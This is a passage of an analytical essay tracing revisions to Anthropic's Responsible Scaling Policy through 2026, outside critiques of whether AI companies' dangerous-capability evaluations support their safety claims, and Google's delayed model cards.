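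Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined the next weapons threshold as substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic expected a model that reached this threshold to need ASL-4 safeguards, which it planned to explain in a future update. Its only remaining deadline was to describe the safeguards before training or deploying such a model. Anthropic therefore knew what it was testing for, but it had given up the head start that its 2023 promise was meant to secure. It never published the ASL-4 standard.

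Anthropic made the second change on 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced ASL-3 protections for Opus 4. Version 2.1 had said that internal employees must not be able to steal a model's weights, with an exception in a footnote for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state. Anthropic posted a notice calling this a minor revision. Nine days later, a critic on an AI safety forum pointed out that the exception covered any employee with access to systems that process the weights, and that Anthropic had not said how many employees had such access.

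The footnote narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which made the policy's requirements for missing that standard less likely to apply. Under version 2.1, if Anthropic could not meet the standard, it had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not find them, it had to delete the weights, and it could not train an equally capable model until it met the standard.

Anthropic argued that insiders add little to the danger ASL-3 addresses. It reasoned that a biological catastrophe of this kind would require many people to have an unguarded model, and that they would be more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. This ranking of the two routes is reasonable, but it is a less convincing reason to ignore theft, since one employee who published the weights would permanently give everyone an unguarded model.

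*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) later provided some evidence for the critics. Karnofsky writes that people disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should stop even technical staff with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower bar in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without some of the security measures it had worked hardest on. Anthropic chose the lower bar in version 2.2, a week before the ASL-3 standard took effect, and did not reverse the change after the criticism. This does not show that Anthropic would have failed the old standard.

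### A separate document for the law

Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had to decide which document would be its legally binding framework. It wrote a new one, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy. Gallagher, who notes that Anthropic had endorsed the bill, calls the new document significantly thinner than the RSP. She writes that it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so only Anthropic's vague promises are enforceable, not the detailed ones in the RSP.

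Anthropic has reasonable grounds for having two documents. It uses "catastrophic risk" in the RSP for existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, while the law's definition also covers much smaller disasters. A company may also hesitate to publish ambitious goals if a prosecutor can fine it for missing them. But neither reason explains why the legal document lacks firm safeguards that Anthropic already had in operation. Anthropic has repeatedly promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections, so it could have made them binding without adding to its burden.

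If the RSP is separate from the framework that the law refers to, Anthropic can also remove a promise from it without being legally required to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. It would still be liable for misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic still referred readers to separate compliance documents for its legal duties, so Gallagher's criticism had not changed the arrangement.

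### Version 3.0 and the end of the promise to pause

Anthropic replaced its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions, including version 2.2 (2025), opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed that sentence and now divides its safeguards into those it plans to adopt regardless of what others do and those it recommends for the whole industry. It writes of the industry-wide safeguards, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

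Two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, compared the old and new commitments. The main differences that Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, identify are these:

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training and deployment | No general promise to pause |
| Theft of weights by states | Stronger security required at the upper thresholds | Recommended for the industry |
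| Automated AI research | One threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, a higher one for dramatic acceleration | Only the acceleration threshold |
| Misalignment risk at the entry-level threshold | A written case that Anthropic had reduced the risk to acceptable levels | No such case required |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Included | Removed without explanation |
| Public reporting | Reports on particular models and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some internal models, and a roadmap of safety goals |

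Anthropic disclosed this change itself, although its announcement used milder language than the policy text. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) discussed "more realistic unilateral commitments" and never used the word "pause". But Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from implied unilateral pauses the biggest change in the new version in his own post the same day.

The removal of the entry-level research threshold got less attention than the pause. On 10 February, Anthropic had written that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. As with the insider footnote, it relaxed a requirement just as the requirement was about to apply, though this time the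 new Risk Reports would cover much of the same material.

### Why Anthropic gave it up

Anthropic's main argument is that a careful company that stops while competitors continue may leave the world less safe, because the total danger depends on every developer. The companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its place at the frontier, where it can do useful safety research and influence policy. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

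Under the original plan, evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would alarm governments, and they would impose the same safeguards on all developers. Anthropic found that the evidence was never clear enough. By 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. Karnofsky thinks this uncertainty could last a long time, and that a company that paused during it would appear to be raising a false alarm.

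The higher safeguards were also extremely hard to meet. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the upper thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect a model's weights against states by then without pausing for years or slowing down to the same effect. RAND had judged the security needed against the most capable attackers "currently not possible".

He also argues that the old policy discouraged honest risk assessment. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed an upper threshold, it would have had to stop, which would have hurt the company severely and, he believed, done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he expected the pressure to grow. He expects honest Risk Reports to be easier to write now that such a finding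 no longer automatically forces Anthropic to stop.

Karnofsky also thinks modest goals can get more done. He argues that the old policy worked well for jailbreaks because resisting them was difficult but possible, and the policy got many busy teams to cooperate on it. In his view, the ASL-4 goals were so remote that staff could only try approaches unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope. His analogy is a runner who goes faster when trying for a personal best than for a world record. The new roadmap therefore contains goals that are "ambitious but achievable", and the main penalty for missing them is embarrassment.

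Some early evidence supports this. In February Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its weapons filters at least as well as all participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met, and finishing early could also mean that the goal was too easy.

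### The case against

Williams and Freund were opposed at first but ended up mildly in favour. They accept the argument about competition, and they think it is better to admit a constraint than to keep a promise nobody will honour. The old promise already allowed exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic let itself loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rogue state being close to causing a catastrophe. From version 2.0 it could do so if any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Stein-Perlman noticed this broader exception the day it appeared and wanted Anthropic to promise a much louder alarm if it ever used it.

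The old promise had some effect even with the exit. Anthropic started from strong safeguards and had to justify lowering them, whereas now it starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund think this change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal that the danger was real, because it would have required a sacrifice from Anthropic. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits high risk and then defends the release won't have the same effect. Williams and Freund worry less than other critics do, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause and partly because the exit had always made the promise conditional.

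How much was lost depends largely on whether Anthropic would ever have paused. The events of spring 2025 support Williams and Freund's pessimism, since Anthropic narrowed a much smaller requirement when it came due. Gallagher quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". But if the promise was never credible, Anthropic shares the blame for letting people believe it. Karnofsky concedes that the company gave the impression that it was binding itself. Version 2.1 of the policy called the required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for about a month when that version came out, and he now describes the upper goals as "not close to achievable". Employees, legislators and other companies had good reason to believe what Anthropic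 published.

The argument about pressure is sound, but it supports another remedy at least as well. If staff who fear a pause can't be trusted to judge whether a model is dangerous, Anthropic could have outsiders judge instead and keep the requirement to pause. Version 3.0 goes only part of the way towards this. It requires an external review when a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report has significant redactions. Karnofsky says the threshold is this high because experienced reviewers without conflicts of interest are scarce, and because an unreasonable reviewer with access to secrets could do harm. He admits that it should ideally be lower, and that the team set it there partly because they ran out of time. METR has since reviewed some of Anthropic's risk reports.

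Williams and Freund also point out that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should have been lobbying harder for regulation. They suggest promises that no competitor could exploit, such as a minimum budget for the roadmap or a board vote before releasing the most capable models. These are good suggestions because they do not depend on whether a pause is wise.

The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index went further and asked Anthropic to restore the commitment to pause. Restoring only the old wording would also bring back the old way out of the commitment and the undefined safeguards. A new commitment would improve on the one Anthropic abandoned only if it had a threshold that outsiders could verify and safeguards specified in writing.

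### Corrections, and a threshold crossed

Version 3.1 followed on 2 April 2026 and is the clearest case of readers' comments changing the text. Anthropic wrote that "readers noted" two unclear passages, but didn't name the readers. One passage defined the remaining research threshold as AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either that AI systems were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is much harder to reach. The other edit made explicit that the company could still pause whenever it thought it should. The edits clarified the policy but did not restore anything whose removal critics of version 3.0 had objected to.

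Later in April, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, request external reviews and approve the reviewers. This addresses a small part of the complaint that Anthropic evaluates itself, though Anthropic did not credit anyone for the change.

In version 3.4, of 8 July, Anthropic revised the research threshold again. The threshold does not count as crossed if AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors slow it down by as much, because overall progress would not be accelerating. Anthropic also cut the guaranteed readership of unredacted Risk Reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 people. It relies on those readers to object if the public version hides too much, so the check is now weaker, although 200 is still a lot of people. Anthropic logged both changes, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a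 section on policy changes since the previous report. Readers no longer need to compare two documents line by line to find such changes, as they did to find the promise that disappeared in March 2025.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had concluded in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, that the model had probably not met it. The two statements are compatible because the system card's conclusion is about one model, while the statement to investors is about where the research is heading.

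Under version 2.2, the nearest equivalent threshold required security against theft by states before Anthropic trained or deployed a model that reached it. Anthropic would have had to achieve that security, stop, or invoke the policy's exit clause and tell the US government how dangerous the situation was. Version 3.4 required none of these. It still promised a delay if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up, or strong evidence that all its close competitors had good safeguards, but Karnofsky expected little from these promises. The critics were right that deleting the commitment would matter, and it did in less than nine months. Karnofsky could reply that Anthropic made the finding openly, as he had said it would once a finding no longer carried an automatic penalty.

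Twenty days after that filing, Anthropic slowed down anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei's decision shows that a company can pause without a rule that forces it to, which supports Karnofsky's preference for discretion. It also weakens the claim that competition makes any unilateral pause pointless, although six weeks is far shorter than the years Karnofsky thought the old policy might demand. Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes, but it may yet make a firmer commitment. Its October roadmap promised a new policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according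 to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

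## Whether system cards' test results support their safety claims

Karnofsky has described feeling pressure at Anthropic to find that its models lacked dangerous abilities. Until May 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released their models on the grounds that the models were not capable enough to need the stronger safeguards in the companies' frameworks. Several outside researchers checked whether the test scores in the system cards supported this claim.

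### What it takes to rule out a danger

Developers can't ask amateurs to build a biological weapon, so they use substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. For the scores to support a claim that a model is safe, the developer has to say what score would have been too high. Scores also have to track how dangerous the model is, and ideally the test is easier than the real task, so that a model that fails the test would almost certainly fail at the real task. Testers have to bring out the model's best performance, and the model has to be able to get a result that would have led the developer to the opposite conclusion.

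In one test described in the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from February 2025, Anthropic gave the model 13 subtasks that together approximate acquiring a dangerous virus. A score below 50% would rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards, and a score above 80% would point to needing them. Claude scored 69.7%, so Anthropic reported that the test was inconclusive and relied on its other evidence.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biology tests of eight companies. They argue that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous, because written questions leave out much of the difficulty of real laboratory work. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but the developer can no longer cite that test as evidence of safety.

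If a developer does a poor job of eliciting a model's abilities, a low score doesn't show that the model lacks them. Stein-Perlman gives two examples in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, June 2025). Meta took low scores on some cybersecurity tests as evidence that its model was not dangerous. Other researchers reran the tests with better methods, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thinks the model was harmless, but that Meta had no good grounds for saying so. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72.

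### OpenAI's biology tests for o1-preview

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview. Its tests had shown the model was significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so OpenAI raised its risk rating in this area from low to medium. A high rating would have blocked the release until safeguards brought the risk down. OpenAI decided against a high rating because a novice would also need hands-on laboratory skills "that the models cannot replace".

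Luca Righetti (2024), in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, examined the three multiple-choice tests that OpenAI offered as evidence. Righetti asked whether each test was clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory, and whether the model clearly failed it. A test can rule out the danger only if both are true.

Finding the error in a laboratory protocol, as ProtocolQA requires, is probably easier than coaching a novice, so a clear failure would have been good evidence that the model couldn't do the latter. But the final model scored 81%. Human experts with internet access had scored about 79%, according to the benchmark's creators, and OpenAI didn't mention the human score.

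A near-final version of o1-preview scored 69.1% on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical details that scientists rarely publish. OpenAI gave no expert score for comparison, so outsiders could not tell whether that was a pass or a failure.

The third test, on planning how to copy and combine pieces of DNA, did show a gap between the model and experts. The model scored 39.4%, about halfway between random guessing (20%) and experts (60%). But the test is harder than some of what an attacker would need to do, so a model could fail it and still help one. The experts also had specialised DNA software, which the model lacked. The US AI Safety Institute later gave o1-preview and other models such tools and saw no clear improvement, which favours OpenAI on this point.

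Righetti also argued that when a model is tested working alone, its score may be a poor guide to what a person can do with it. In an earlier OpenAI study, novices answering long biology questions scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o's help, although GPT-4o by itself may have scored close to zero. These figures come from different documents, and OpenAI may have changed the questions in between, so they may not be comparable.

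Righetti concluded that the evidence didn't show whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. OpenAI released the model before finishing a hands-on laboratory test it was developing with Los Alamos National Laboratory. Righetti credited OpenAI with publishing enough detail to make the analysis possible, which other companies had not done.

By the following April, OpenAI had filled two of the gaps. It had rewritten ProtocolQA so models had to write their own answers, recruited 19 PhD scientists to take the new version, and published expert scores for the tacit-knowledge test. A PhD scientist at the 80th percentile scored 63% on that test, so if the questions hadn't changed, o1-preview had outscored most of the experts. OpenAI didn't attribute these improvements to Righetti.

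### o3 and the missing explanation

Those human scores appeared in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. OpenAI placed o3 below the High threshold for biology and repeated its earlier statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Stein-Perlman objected on AI Lab Watch that OpenAI hadn't explained how it reached this conclusion or what results would have changed its mind. He wrote that o3 did well on the first of four biology tests and matched or substantially outperformed experts on the other three. The results in the system card are more mixed than he described.

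| Test | o3's result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on five stages of making a biological threat | Above 20% at every stage, in a version trained not to refuse | None stated |
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | Above the human average | 40% average |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | Below the median expert in every version but one | 42% median, 54% consensus |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | Between the two expert scores | 63% at the 80th percentile, 80% consensus |

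Stein-Perlman was right about virology, partly right about tacit knowledge and mostly wrong about ProtocolQA. The only version of o3 that beat the median expert on ProtocolQA could browse the web and had not been trained to refuse requests, and it scored only 43%. Three months later, in its *ChatGPT agent* system card, OpenAI lowered that score after further work to exclude contamination, such as answers the model could have looked up, which left no model at or above the median.

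His main complaint still holds. The High threshold is about helping novices, and a model can score slightly below PhD scientists and still far above a beginner. OpenAI published four sets of results and a verdict without explaining how the results led to the verdict. It could have argued that ProtocolQA was the deciding test, because a model that troubleshoots worse than the median expert can't guide an amateur. I think that argument would have been weak, but readers could have assessed it. The virology test can't have contributed much to the verdict, since even the much older GPT-4o scored above the human average.

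OpenAI's reasoning on cybersecurity had the same gap. o3 solved 59% of professional-level challenges when given 12 attempts at each, and OpenAI wrote that this was not sufficient to reach High. It mentioned comparing such scores with thresholds but did not say what the thresholds were. This conclusion had better independent support. The security company Pattern Labs ran its own challenges, found that o3 solved none of the four hard ones, and judged that the model would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

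OpenAI rated o3 below High, so its framework did not require the internal report that shows whether safeguards are adequate. OpenAI said it had deployed significant protections anyway, but the lack of an explanation left readers unsure whether those protections were required or extra.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two-to-eight-hour tasks

Stein-Perlman's complaint about Claude 3.7 Sonnet concerned the software tests Anthropic used to assess whether the model could automate AI research. Anthropic considered a model safe in this respect if it could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, and it reported that Claude could not.

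Part of the evidence came from four tasks in RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems from METR. A score of 1 matches a human expert's solution. Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 from its predecessor, but METR had earlier got 0.51 from the predecessor on the same tasks. The gap between the two testers' scores for the predecessor was about ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had warned in the card that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, "owing to internal infrastructural differences". Stein-Perlman assumed this meant that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, though he allowed that there might be a good reason for it.

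However, Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a set of 42 real software problems, not on RE-Bench. Each problem was estimated to take more than an hour, and Claude solved 23% on average, below the 50% threshold Anthropic had set. Some of the problems may take less than two hours, which makes the test easier than the ability it is meant to rule out, as it should be. Readers could also see what score would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic's argument is therefore better than the one OpenAI offered for o3. On a second test, a data-cleaning task, Claude succeeded in 4 of 30 trials (13%) against a threshold of 20%, and Anthropic acknowledged that this was close.

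The weak point is that Anthropic averaged over single attempts. It had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that a 10% success rate is usually easy to improve. If Claude had a 23% chance on every problem, it would solve about 93% of them at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.77^10). The same 23% average would result if Claude always solved the same 23% of problems and never the others, and then ten tries would make no difference. The share it would solve at least once in ten tries is somewhere between 23% and 93%, and the published average doesn't show whether it is above 50%.

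An argument for counting single attempts is that a model working unsupervised may have nobody to pick out its one good answer, although in software an automatic test can often do so. Stein-Perlman said that someone at Anthropic disagreed with him about this and that he couldn't yet reproduce their argument.

His criticism of the elicitation is therefore sound for RE-Bench but unresolved for the test that mattered most. The unresolved question had little short-term consequence because, under the Responsible Scaling Policy then in force, a model that could do these tasks would have undergone further testing before Anthropic had to adopt stronger safeguards.

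### Thresholds that are too high

Anthropic published more thresholds than its competitors, and Stein-Perlman called two of those for Claude 4 "absurd". One was for a set of 33 questions about biological weapons. In the version for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the threshold was matching or beating experts on more than 80% of the questions. The model beat them on 17, about half, which left it well below the threshold.

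In one trial, people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Anthropic wrote that a fivefold improvement would mean significant additional risk. Ho and Berg noticed that participants without the model scored about 25%, so a fivefold improvement would require a score of about 125%. They couldn't tell whether that was possible because Anthropic had not published the range of the scale.

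This objection is less damaging than it first appears, because Anthropic also had a lower limit that the trial could have exceeded. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, it treated an improvement of up to 2.8 times as acceptable. The two groups without the model averaged 24% and 27%, so averages above roughly 67% and 76% with its help would have broken that limit. The actual averages were 50% and 57%, an improvement of about 2.1 times, and no participant produced a convincing plan without critical errors. But the conclusion depended on the 2.8 limit, and Anthropic did not explain where that number came from.

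The companies seem not to have answered Stein-Perlman in public. None of the replies to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* on the forum LessWrong is identifiably from company staff. One commenter defended high thresholds, arguing that tests exaggerate models' practical usefulness because they require little long-term memory or learning. Another said that Claude Sonnet 4 could already find previously unknown security flaws, and blamed poor elicitation for the low cybersecurity scores. Stein-Perlman wondered whether these tests mattered much, since he didn't expect the results to affect companies' release decisions.

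### What the reports leave out

Stein-Perlman admitted he had cherry-picked his examples of bad elicitation because companies published too little for a systematic study. Two other groups systematically studied the companies' reporting.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results. Their co-authors included Righetti and people from METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that writes virology tests. The group consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria. For example, a developer should include a sample question, describe how it elicited the model's capabilities, compare the model's performance with people's, and say what evidence would have changed its conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and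 publish that body's statement instead. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a report on a useless test could still meet every criterion.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the three authors independently scored each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and then all three settled disagreements. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the scores.

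Some criteria are alternatives to each other, so fewer than 28 apply to any one test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for o3's ProtocolQA results but only 8 of 22 for its results on long biology questions. By the same measure, Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. If each criterion is judged by its best example in any of the three reports, the companies together at least partly met 16 of 23 and fully met eight, so they could improve considerably by copying each other.

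None of the reports met the other seven. The most important omissions were sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the conditions that would have changed the company's conclusion. Stein-Perlman had complained about the last two. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally but hadn't published them, while Anthropic published a threshold for each test without explaining how it combines the results into a verdict. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole. They suggest that it publish in advance a set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk. The company could still revise this set later.

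Two examples from Reed and colleagues show how much an omission can hide about a model's abilities. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, Gemini was ahead of experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. OpenAI used an easier version of SecureBio's virology test, with a single correct choice per question. On that version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, which requires every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Expert virologists average about 22% on the harder version, even on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's card therefore showed no progress in virology, although o3 had improved on o1 and outscored the experts.

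Righetti helped write and apply the standard, so these results are not independent of the earlier critique of o1-preview. This is less of a problem than it would be for a bare rating, because the criteria and the reasons for each score are published. Stein-Perlman had also reached similar conclusions on his own.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined who did the testing and under what conditions, which STREAM mostly leaves out. It scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators, from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive) on nine subjects. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25). They scored lowest on the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) and on the integrity of the process (0.15), which covers how the company chose its evaluators, who paid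 them and any conflicts of interest. Only three reports gave any information about the integrity of the process, and some of it concerned the people hired to provide human scores. Scores also varied within companies, with Google DeepMind's four documents having averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

None of the 20 reports stated when its results would expire. If a developer adds tools to a model after release, or users find better ways to prompt it, the old scores describe a weaker system than the one people are using. Righetti had raised this concern about o1-preview, because OpenAI planned to let users connect the model to outside tools and hadn't said whether it would repeat the tests.

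The conditions of access can change a result too. SecureBio was partway through testing ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI system that browses the web and carries out tasks, when the system apparently changed. It began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of after long chains of searches, and it scored below OpenAI's o3 model on two sets of questions. OpenAI disclosed this in the system card. Without that explanation, readers would have taken the low scores as a sign of lower risk. Of the 21 laws, norms and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, only two called for reports to disclose evaluators' access and resources.

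### The move to precautionary safeguards

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model could help amateurs make weapons, but it had decided that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It made the same decision for the main reasoning model in *GPT-5*. Stein-Perlman noted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that by late August Google DeepMind and xAI were also saying their best models might have dangerous biological abilities. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) stated that the model's biology capabilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines".

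This appears to vindicate the critics, who had asked companies to stop claiming they had ruled out dangers when they hadn't, but it may also be that the models had simply improved. The second explanation can be checked for OpenAI, because the company gave ChatGPT agent the same four biology tests as o3.

ChatGPT agent's results barely differed from those of earlier models. In virology it scored no higher than they did. On ProtocolQA it got the best score so far but remained below the median expert. On tacit knowledge it was again between the two expert scores, and on the long questions both it and o3 with browsing scored above 20% at every stage. If these four tests had been enough to keep o3 below High, they should have been enough to keep ChatGPT agent below High too.

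OpenAI had some new evidence. SecureBio gave the agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, and it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. SecureBio's experts also thought the agent's ability to combine many sources would be particularly useful to an attacker. OpenAI described the agent as an incremental improvement on models that were already close to the threshold, and reasonably argued that several small improvements together could bring a model across it. But OpenAI had also changed what it required as proof. It had released o3 under the lower rating without explaining how it had ruled out the danger, and in July it gave the agent the higher rating because it was no longer confident that it could rule the danger out.

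I think this supports the critics on the reasoning but doesn't settle whether the earlier models were dangerous. Ho and Berg judged Anthropic's decision largely justified, but concluded that existing tests give no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to build biological weapons. Sceptics point out that this work requires hands-on skill and well-equipped laboratories, which written tests hardly cover. Judging the decision justified is consistent with doubting the evidence, because precautionary safeguards are meant for cases where the evidence is inconclusive.

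There is little sign that the critiques caused the change, and neither company credited an outside critic. Anthropic acted before Stein-Perlman's June post, and its Claude 3.7 Sonnet card had warned in February of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI said in April that it expected to cross the threshold soon. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* later said that the company was putting protections in place while it continued to invest in laboratory studies with novices.

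Anthropic also applied its new caution unevenly. It released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4 but without ASL-3 protections, because it judged that the smaller model was still below the thresholds of concern. Stein-Perlman pointed out that Anthropic kept describing Sonnet 4 as less capable than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had written that one set of biology tests could no longer rule out danger because the model did too well on it. Anthropic didn't repeat that warning for Claude 4.

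Once a company accepts that its model may be dangerous, its safety case depends on its filters and security. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their filters were robust. He found almost no information about Google DeepMind's filters and thought xAI's claims were dubious. The Centre for the Governance of AI has since noted, in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective. Outside readers therefore have trouble judging the safeguards, much as they did with the test scores.

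### The reasoning in 2026

By 2026 written biology tests could no longer support the claim that a leading model was harmless. In April SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the model exceeded every human expert's score on its tests of expert knowledge. Its performance on longer practical tasks was strong but less conclusive. SecureBio also said that it had access for one week and that OpenAI had switched off the biological content filters. Most of the reports in the Audit Cards study lacked this kind of detail.

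Anthropic's reasoning about automated research also changed. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card of February 2025, it compared a score of 23% with a threshold of 50% and treated the matter as settled. In the 2026 system card that Zinner compared with Anthropic's statement to investors, the company was more candid about uncertainty and concluded only that the model had probably not met its research threshold. The threshold is also different. It now concerns how fast AI progress as a whole is accelerating, which a test of one model's software skills can't measure. An outsider could question the 2025 conclusion by rerunning public software problems with better elicitation, but questioning the 2026 conclusion would require evidence about the pace of research inside Anthropic, most of which only the company has.

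## Google's late and missing model cards

Outsiders can only dispute test results that a developer has published. Twice within a year, Google released a leading model to the public before publishing any safety results for it.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" defence

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available free to anyone on 25 March 2025 without publishing any information about safety testing. The date comes from a timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to AI development, but its timeline agrees with press reports and Google's own documents where they overlap.

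Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, listed Google's promises to publish such reports. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to include tests for dangerous capabilities, as far as Google could responsibly disclose them. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and in Seoul in 2024. A spokesperson told the journalists that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", repeating a statement Google had first given them on 2 April. Google did not answer when they asked whether the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, or its American counterpart had examined the model.

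On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental". Anyone could use the model, so this defence is less reasonable than it would be for a trial with a few invited testers. PauseAI also describes the "preview" version that followed as essentially the same model. Labelling a model experimental can also postpone its card indefinitely. Google DeepMind's public *Model cards* list has no card for the earlier Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a footnote explains that Google released it only as an experimental model.

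Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model. It omitted the results of dangerous-capability tests, which matter most for severe risks, and left them to separate reports, "including one coming soon". It also put off the detailed technical report until the whole 2.5 series was generally available.

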